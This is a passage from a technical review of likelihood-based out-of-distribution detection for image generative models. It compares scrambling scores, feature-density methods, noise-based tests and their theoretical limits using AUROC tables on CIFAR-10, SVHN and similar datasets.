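The effect is visible in reconstructions. As the model fills in more layers of a portrait of someone in sunglasses, the sunglasses turn into ordinary glasses and then disappear. When a model trained on clothing reconstructs digits the same way, the digits begin to look like clothes.

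The score is the usual bound $\mathcal{L}$ minus $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$. Each bound equals $\log p_\theta(x)$ minus a KL divergence, so the log-likelihood itself drops out:

$$\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^{>k}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

A high value indicates an outlier, whereas scrambling gives outliers low values. Filling in details from the training distribution makes the reconstruction more like an inlier, which should worsen its fit to an outlier more than its fit to an inlier. Scrambling instead makes the image itself less like an inlier, so the log-likelihood should fall further when the original image is an inlier.

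On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.268 for the usual bound to 0.964, and to 0.984 with a tighter estimate that averages 250 samples. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the usual bound did worse than chance, while the ratio reached 0.811 with a four-layer model and 0.891 with a ten-layer model. The compression-based score was slightly higher on the same four-layer model, at 0.833, so the ratio's advantage there is that it requires no assumption about image files.

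The main difficulty is choosing $k$. The average scores for the four-layer model, in bits per dimension, are:

| | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (inliers) | 14.1 | 50.6 | 72.0 |
| SVHN | 7.6 | 61.4 | 91.3 |

With $k=1$, inliers have the higher average score, which is the wrong order, and $k=2$ corrects it. On Fashion-MNIST, however, $k=1$ gave the best results. Havtorn and colleagues report the value of $k$ with the highest AUROC for each pair, but choosing $k$ this way requires knowing the outliers. For practical use, they propose computing the score for every $k$ and using the one at which the image differs most from inliers. That takes $L-1$ passes through the network, and their main results do not show how well it works.

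### Densities of learned features

Two detectors from 2025 don't subtract anything from the log-likelihood. They fit a density to features from a pre-trained image network instead of to pixels, because the features should describe content more than texture. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that using such features helped a flow trained on CIFAR-10.

Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The model's log-density had an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, and 0.731 with the roles exchanged. The compression-based score with PixelCNN++ reached at most 0.583 on the first pair, whose two sets have very similar textures. But the classifier learns its features from labelled images, while scrambling and the compression-based score use no labels. Järve and colleagues compare their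 scores with the detectors in OpenOOD, a public benchmark suite.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) also tests networks that learn without labels. The inliers are ImageNet photographs, which span 1,000 classes, and the table averages results over four sets of outliers. The two other methods in the table use the same features. One measures the distance to the nearest training images, and the other how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

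| Network that supplies the features | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |

Most of the ability to detect outliers comes from the pre-trained network, since the choice of network changed the AUROC by almost 0.3 and the choice of method changed it by at most about 0.03. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, the density had an AUROC of 0.993 with DINOv2 features but 0.414 with MAE features, which means that with MAE it tended to rank outliers as more typical than inliers.

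The density model itself needs little compute. It trained in about 12 minutes on one graphics card and then scored 1,500 feature vectors per second, not counting the time to extract them. Unlike this method, scrambling needs no pre-trained feature network, but it does need a generative model of the pixels.

### Noise scaled by similarity

In February 2026, Kim and Yoon proposed changing the test image before computing its likelihood. Their experiment with noisy house numbers worked only because they knew which images were outliers. For an unknown image, they use a network pre-trained on ImageNet to compare its features with those stored from the training images, and take the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$. They then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a standard deviation of 0.04 and a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.16. The score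 is the log-likelihood of the noisy image, with no subtraction.

They tested this on a residual flow, along with plain likelihood, the PNG correction and the noise-based ratio.

| Inliers and outliers | Plain likelihood | PNG correction | Noise-based ratio | Scaled noise | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
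| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both older corrections failed on the last pair, where plain likelihood worked well. A method that offsets the higher likelihood of simple images can overcorrect when the outliers are more complex than the inliers.

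Scaled noise did well on all five pairs, but similarity alone did at least as well on each. The method still worked when Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image. The flow can then respond only to the strength of the noise, which is set by the similarity.

One experiment tested whether the likelihood adds anything by replacing the real similarities with random ones that separated inliers from outliers only moderately (AUROC about 0.76). With SVHN as the inliers, scaled noise raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the likelihood alone has an AUROC above 0.99 on the same pairs, so the noise had destroyed most of the information in the likelihood.

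The detector was weak when the outliers were MNIST digits that had been rotated (0.618), shifted (0.703) or sheared (0.698). These changes alter an image's arrangement but barely affect its complexity. Scrambling is designed to respond to arrangement, but it also has difficulty with handwritten digits. Kim and Yoon do not include scrambling among their baselines.

### Testing the noise of a flow

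In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues used no likelihood at all. They use a continuous normalizing flow, which turns an image into noise through a smooth, reversible process. If the flow were exact, an inlier would become 3,072 independent values from a standard Gaussian. A single image therefore provides enough values for a statistical test.

The method applies two tests to the noise values. The Anderson–Darling test checks whether they follow the expected Gaussian distribution. The other test checks for patterns between positions using the noise's power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. For independent Gaussian values, the spectrum's standard deviation equals its mean, and regular patterns raise the ratio of standard deviation to mean. The final score is whichever of the two results is more extreme compared with held-out inliers. Users also set the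 threshold from these inliers, so they can choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

| Inliers and outliers | Plain likelihood | Test on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.910 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.986 |

The method needs one pass from image to noise, and the tests take negligible time. Scrambling would need that pass and a likelihood calculation for both the original image and each scrambled copy. The first result in the table is about the same as stirring's result with PixelCNN++, but Bomatter and colleagues did not test scrambling on their flow.

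Differences in how images are resized make comparisons between papers even less certain. Bomatter and colleagues shrink the faces to the size of CIFAR-10 images. They cite another detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the faces. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images makes them blurry, and the blur is easy to detect.

Their own detector has trouble with large areas of constant colour. The flow fails to turn these areas into Gaussian noise, so they remain visible in the output, much as the outlines of digits did in the older flows that Kirichenko and colleagues studied. This happens with CIFAR-10 photographs as well as house numbers, so the detector rejects some inliers because they have a plain background.

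## Which outliers the score can and cannot separate

The scrambling score detects an outlier only if scrambling lowers the outlier's log-likelihood by less than it lowers an inlier's. An image that looks very strange to a person can still lose as much log-likelihood as an inlier, so each kind of outlier needs a separate prediction.

### Outliers without a fixed layout

If scrambling does not change the distribution of a set of outliers, their average score is zero. They should then separate well unless their individual scores vary widely, as those of noise do. Images of house numbers have a layout, but a model trained on CIFAR-10 could not have learned it, and stirring separated these images well.

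Textures such as gravel or cloth should also score near zero, and they would be a useful test because a fairly recent model's loss detects them poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used the loss of a Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet photographs at 256×256 pixels, as an outlier score. The loss detected plant and animal photographs reasonably well but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. It should reconstruct a rotated texture about as well, but a rotated photograph of a dog less accurately, so the change in loss might detect textures that the loss misses, though the paper did not test this.

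A quarter turn swaps horizontal and vertical stripes. If a collection contains both directions equally often, the changes in log-likelihood average zero. But a model that predicts horizontal edges better will give some striped images positive scores and others negative ones, which widens their spread.

### Rotated and mirrored inliers

In theory, stirring should detect an inlier photograph that someone has turned upside down but miss one that someone has mirrored. The stirring scores of a picture's eight orientations add up to zero, so some orientations must score below the original unless all eight are equally likely. Suppose that a photograph's mirror image is as likely as the original, and that each of the other six orientations is 100 nats less likely. The original and its mirror image then both score 600, and the other six each score −200.

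*Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) compares several other detectors on such images with its own method, LPath. A VAE's likelihood combines how well the model reconstructs an image with how usual the image's latent code is, so a good value of one can hide a bad value of the other. LPath records the reconstruction error and two measures of the code separately, then fits a simple density to these three numbers on the training images. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) introduces DoSE, which does something similar with other quantities, such as the separate terms of a flow's log-likelihood.

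The table gives AUROCs from the comparison by Huang and colleagues. "Upside-down" means flipped top to bottom.

| Inliers and outliers | VAE likelihood bound | DoSE | Diffusion model (DDPM) | LPath, one VAE | LPath, two VAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.57 | – | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, mirrored CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
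| CIFAR-10, upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SVHN, mirrored SVHN | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| SVHN, upside-down SVHN | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Detectors that separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly do little better than guessing on flipped photographs. Morningstar and colleagues tested six scores with Glow, and none exceeded 0.51 on mirrored CIFAR-10 images or 0.54 on upside-down ones. Upside-down clothing images from Fashion-MNIST were easier to detect, with the VAE's bound reaching 0.83 and the diffusion model 0.89.

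A model's log-likelihood can drop consistently when photographs are turned upside down and still give an AUROC near 0.5, because the variation between photographs can hide the drop. Stirring removes most of that variation by comparing each picture with scrambled copies of itself. With the scores of 600 and −200 from the example above, and an assumed standard deviation of 250 in each group, stirring would have an AUROC of 0.99. Its largest advantage over other detectors may therefore be on upside-down photographs.

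Umapathi and colleagues flipped inliers only to compute the score and never tested the flipped images as outliers. Such a test would need no further runs of the model, because the eight log-likelihoods used to compute an image's stirring score are enough to compute the scores of its other seven orientations.

Their results suggest that stirring would do poorly on upside-down house numbers. Under the model trained on SVHN, turning an image upside down usually left its log-likelihood about the same. The stirring scores of an image and its upside-down copy differ by eight times as much as their log-likelihoods, so stirring should also be near chance. House numbers turned on their side should be easier to detect, since quarter turns clearly lowered the likelihood.

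Only some users would want to detect rotated inliers. An upside-down X-ray may indicate a fault in a hospital's software, but a phone photograph taken sideways only needs to be rotated. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that many systems should handle such mild changes instead of flagging them.

### New subjects with a familiar layout

Outliers that share the inliers' layout should be hard to detect. Many CIFAR-10 photographs show sky above and ground or water below. A model that has learned this layout will give a lower likelihood to a CIFAR-10 ship when it is turned upside down, but also to an upside-down mountain or camel from CIFAR-100. If the likelihood drops by about the same amount for both, the scrambling score can't separate the images, even if the outlier's subject is unfamiliar to the model.

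The main study did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. On this pair, the best AUROC in the comparison by Huang and colleagues was 0.62, and the six scores that Morningstar and colleagues computed with Glow ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. The compression-based score did no better. Detectors that use features from a trained classifier do much better, but they rely on labelled images for training. These figures show that a high AUROC on house numbers is weak evidence that a score can separate close pairs, but they don't show how well stirring would do.

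Two results from the main study don't fit the prediction neatly. CIFAR-10 includes cars and CompCars consists entirely of them, presumably with similar road backgrounds. Yet Umapathi and colleagues report that stirring was clearly below its ceiling on only one of their 72 pairs, letters against digits, so it must have separated CompCars from CIFAR-10 well. The cars in CompCars may be larger in the frame or seen from different angles. Resizing could also explain the separation, because CompCars photographs had to be shrunk to 32×32 pixels, while CIFAR-10 images are already that size.

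In the other result, scrambling improved detection between two collections of chest X-rays that the researchers describe as a close pair, even though both show ribs, lungs and heart in the same places. Differences in how the images were framed could explain this too. A cleaner test would leave one class, such as ships, out of the model's training set and use it as the outliers, because all the images would come from one source and have gone through the same processing.

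### Why no score detects every outlier

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for every detector that tests one image at a time, there is some outlier distribution on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector uses the exact distribution of the inliers.

The proof relies on the fact that a detector reduces each image to a single score, which many different images can share. A distribution of outliers can be built by taking all the inliers with a particular score, moving their probability onto just some of them, and repeating this for many scores. Each score is then exactly as common among outliers as among inliers, so the detector flags the same fraction of both at any threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5. The proof only requires that a non-negligible fraction of inliers have scores that different images share.

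The earlier two-patch example shows this for the scrambling score. Among its inliers, the layout AB had probability 0.7, and BA, AA and BB had 0.1 each. AA and BB both score zero. Suppose the outliers have the same probabilities, except that every BB is replaced by an AA whose texture contributes the same amount to the log-likelihood. AA then has probability 0.2 and BB never occurs. The outliers' scores have the same distribution as the inliers' scores, so the score can't separate the two groups. The lower-tail cutoff doesn't help, because AA and BB also have the same log-likelihood.

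The theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because every outlier in its construction is an image that could also have been an inlier, and few users would want a detector to reject it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that if inliers and outliers never overlap, the exact density of the inliers separates them perfectly. They conclude that researchers need to say which outliers they want to detect. The task can be easy once the outliers are known. When they trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of Fashion-MNIST clothing and also lower that of MNIST digits, the AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of the clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

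Choosing a transformation is an indirect way of specifying the outliers, because the score is a likelihood ratio between inliers and scrambled inliers. One-dimensional data makes the assumption visible. Let the inliers follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let the "scrambling" reflect each point, turning $x$ into $-x$. For a model with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1,

$$\log p(x)-\log p(-x)=2\mu x,$$

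so with the exact model the score is $2x$, and points further to the right rank as more normal. The table compares this score with plain likelihood for outliers that have the same standard deviation but different means.

| Mean of the outliers | Relation to the inliers | AUROC, plain likelihood | AUROC, change under reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Reflected inliers | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0 | Unchanged by reflection | 0.64 | 0.76 |
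| 3 | Further out on the same side | 0.86 | 0.08 |

Reflection improves detection in the first two cases and reverses the ranking in the third. The third case would involve outliers that exaggerate the inliers' typical layout. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, seascapes with bright sky above dark water might lose more likelihood when inverted than most inliers do. Stirring would then rank them as more normal than most inliers.

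One remedy is to flag scores that are unusually high as well as unusually low, as DoSE does. *SCOPED* (2025), which presents a detector for diffusion models, uses a related definition of outliers as points outside the "typical set", the set of points whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average. In the Gaussian example, measuring how far $2x$ lies from its average of 2 gives the same ranking as plain likelihood. This corrects the third case but removes the improvement in the other two. For images the two rankings would differ, and the scrambling score could be one of several quantities in a detector like DoSE.

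Whether a point is typical also depends on what you measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of the centre point of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Its distance from the centre is zero, which is highly unusual, but the average of its coordinates is also zero, which is typical.

### Better models and worse detection

The July 2025 paper mainly criticises detectors built on classifiers, but it extends the argument to generative models. In its Gaussian example, with inliers around 0 and outliers around 2, a model whose mean is too low fits the inliers worse than the exact model but detects the outliers better.

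Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found the same effect with images. They treated a pre-trained Glow model as the true distribution, used its samples as the inliers, and briefly trained a second, smaller Glow on those samples. The second model was worse by 0.22 bits per dimension, but it separated celebrity faces from the inliers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the first model.

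Taking a difference does not avoid the conflict. In the 2025 example, the inliers are centred on 0, so reflection leaves their distribution unchanged. The exact model therefore scores every point zero, and the AUROC is 0.5. If the model's mean $\mu$ is slightly too far to the left, the score $2\mu x$ ranks the points in the best possible order and the AUROC is 0.92. An error to the right reverses the order and gives 0.08, and the size of the error has no effect in either direction. With symmetric inliers, as in this extreme example, the score consists entirely of the model's errors.

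When the inliers are centred on 1, any model with a positive mean gives the same ranking, whether the mean is 0.1 or 10. This makes the score less sensitive to the quality of the model, but it does not help detect outliers centred on 3.

Subtracting the scrambled image's log-likelihood does correct another kind of error. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath describe a million equally likely inliers and 10,000 possible outliers. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability onto the outliers, each outlier can become slightly more likely than each inlier. The model's average log-likelihood on inliers is only 0.01 nats below the best possible value, so the mistake would be hard to detect with ordinary measures of quality. But if the outliers include all their own scrambled copies and share the 1% evenly, every outlier scores zero, while inliers still score high as long as their scrambled copies are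 much less likely than they are.

The 2025 paper also gives an example in which the inliers are dogs of 1,000 breeds and cats of 10 breeds, with dogs and cats equally common. A particular dog breed is then 100 times rarer than a particular cat breed, so plain likelihood can make ordinary dogs look much more like outliers than cats. If the model assigns an upside-down dog to the same breed as an upright one, the breed's rarity lowers both likelihoods equally and cancels out of the difference score. Even if it didn't cancel, a factor of 100 is only 4.6 nats, small compared with a drop of several dozen nats. The difference score can therefore be unaffected by some irrelevant distinctions between inliers, but the transformation determines which ones.

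### Thresholds and false alarms

The simple threshold described earlier is a percentile of the scores of held-back inliers, so setting it requires no sample outliers. Morningstar and colleagues set theirs the same way, and they also compare the scores of training and held-back images to check that the model has not memorised its training set. With 1,000 held-back images and a target of 5%, the actual false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

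This procedure controls false alarms but does not estimate how many outliers the detector will miss. A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose the AUROC is 0.95 and the scores of inliers and outliers are Gaussian with the same spread. A threshold that rejects 5% of inliers then catches about 75% of outliers. If one image in a hundred is an outlier, 10,000 images produce about 75 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% leaves 99 false alarms, but the detector catches only half of the outliers.

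False alarms will be most common among inliers whose layout is weak or unusual, such as a small plane in a clear sky, a frog photographed from directly above, or a portrait of someone lying down. If a tenth of the inliers are views from above and half of these fall below the threshold, they alone account for an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. A user who checks only the overall rate won't notice that the detector rejects half of the views from above. Measuring the rate separately for known subgroups would reveal the problem.

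### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can choose or alter an outlier so that the detector accepts it. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool large neural networks, and the scrambling score comes from such a network. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score, because the transformations only move pixels. They can then adjust the image step by step to raise its log-likelihood or lower those of its scrambled copies. An attacker without the model could still try many variants if they can see the detector's decisions.

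The score may separate inliers from outliers by only a small margin. In the invented example used to introduce the procedure, scrambling lowered the log-likelihood of a frog by 85 nats on average and that of a house number by 10. The gap is 75 nats, or about 0.035 bits per dimension. The lower-tail cutoff would do little to catch a house number that closed this gap, because its log-likelihood could fall by about 2,500 nats, from −4,540 to the cutoff of −7,060, before it was rejected.

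Using several transformations may make an attack harder, since the attacker's changes to an image have to work for the sum of all the differences, but the transformations are fixed and public. Umapathi and colleagues did not test their method against attackers, so their results apply only to outliers that nobody designed to evade detection.

### Other models and kinds of data

Umapathi and colleagues leave large autoregressive transformers and diffusion models to future work. A transformer that predicts pixels in order gives an exact log-likelihood, so the formula would apply unchanged. Many image transformers instead predict codes that each stand for a patch of the image. Rearranging an image and encoding it again may produce different codes, in which case the score would no longer be an exact likelihood ratio.

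Diffusion models usually give a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the true difference. If the bound is 300 nats too low for the original image and 320 too low for its scrambled copy, the score overstates the drop by 20 nats. Estimates of the bound also vary with the random noise added to the image. Using the same noise for both images, but rearranging it with the pixels for the copy, should remove some of this variation.

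All the main experiments used 32×32 images. Larger images would help shaking in one respect, because its cuts would affect a smaller share of the image. Cutting an image into quarters separates about 3% of adjacent pixel pairs at 32×32 and 0.4% at 256×256. But the larger image also has 64 times as many pixels, and their local contributions would have to cancel more precisely for the effect of the layout to remain visible.

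For speech and other data recorded over time, Umapathi and colleagues suggest reversing the sequence or cutting it into chunks and shuffling them. The cuts should do little damage. Cutting a one-second recording of 16,000 samples into four chunks separates only three of its 15,999 adjacent pairs, although each join may produce an audible click.

Reversal is riskier, because some kinds of data have the same distribution in both directions. This is true of any single-variable Gaussian process whose statistics don't change over time, since the correlation between its values at two moments depends only on how far apart the moments are. For such data, inliers would have an average score of zero under reversal. Reversal does change the distribution of speech, because many sounds start abruptly and fade slowly. A model might detect reversed speech from these short-range cues alone, much as reversed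 shading can reveal an upside-down face.
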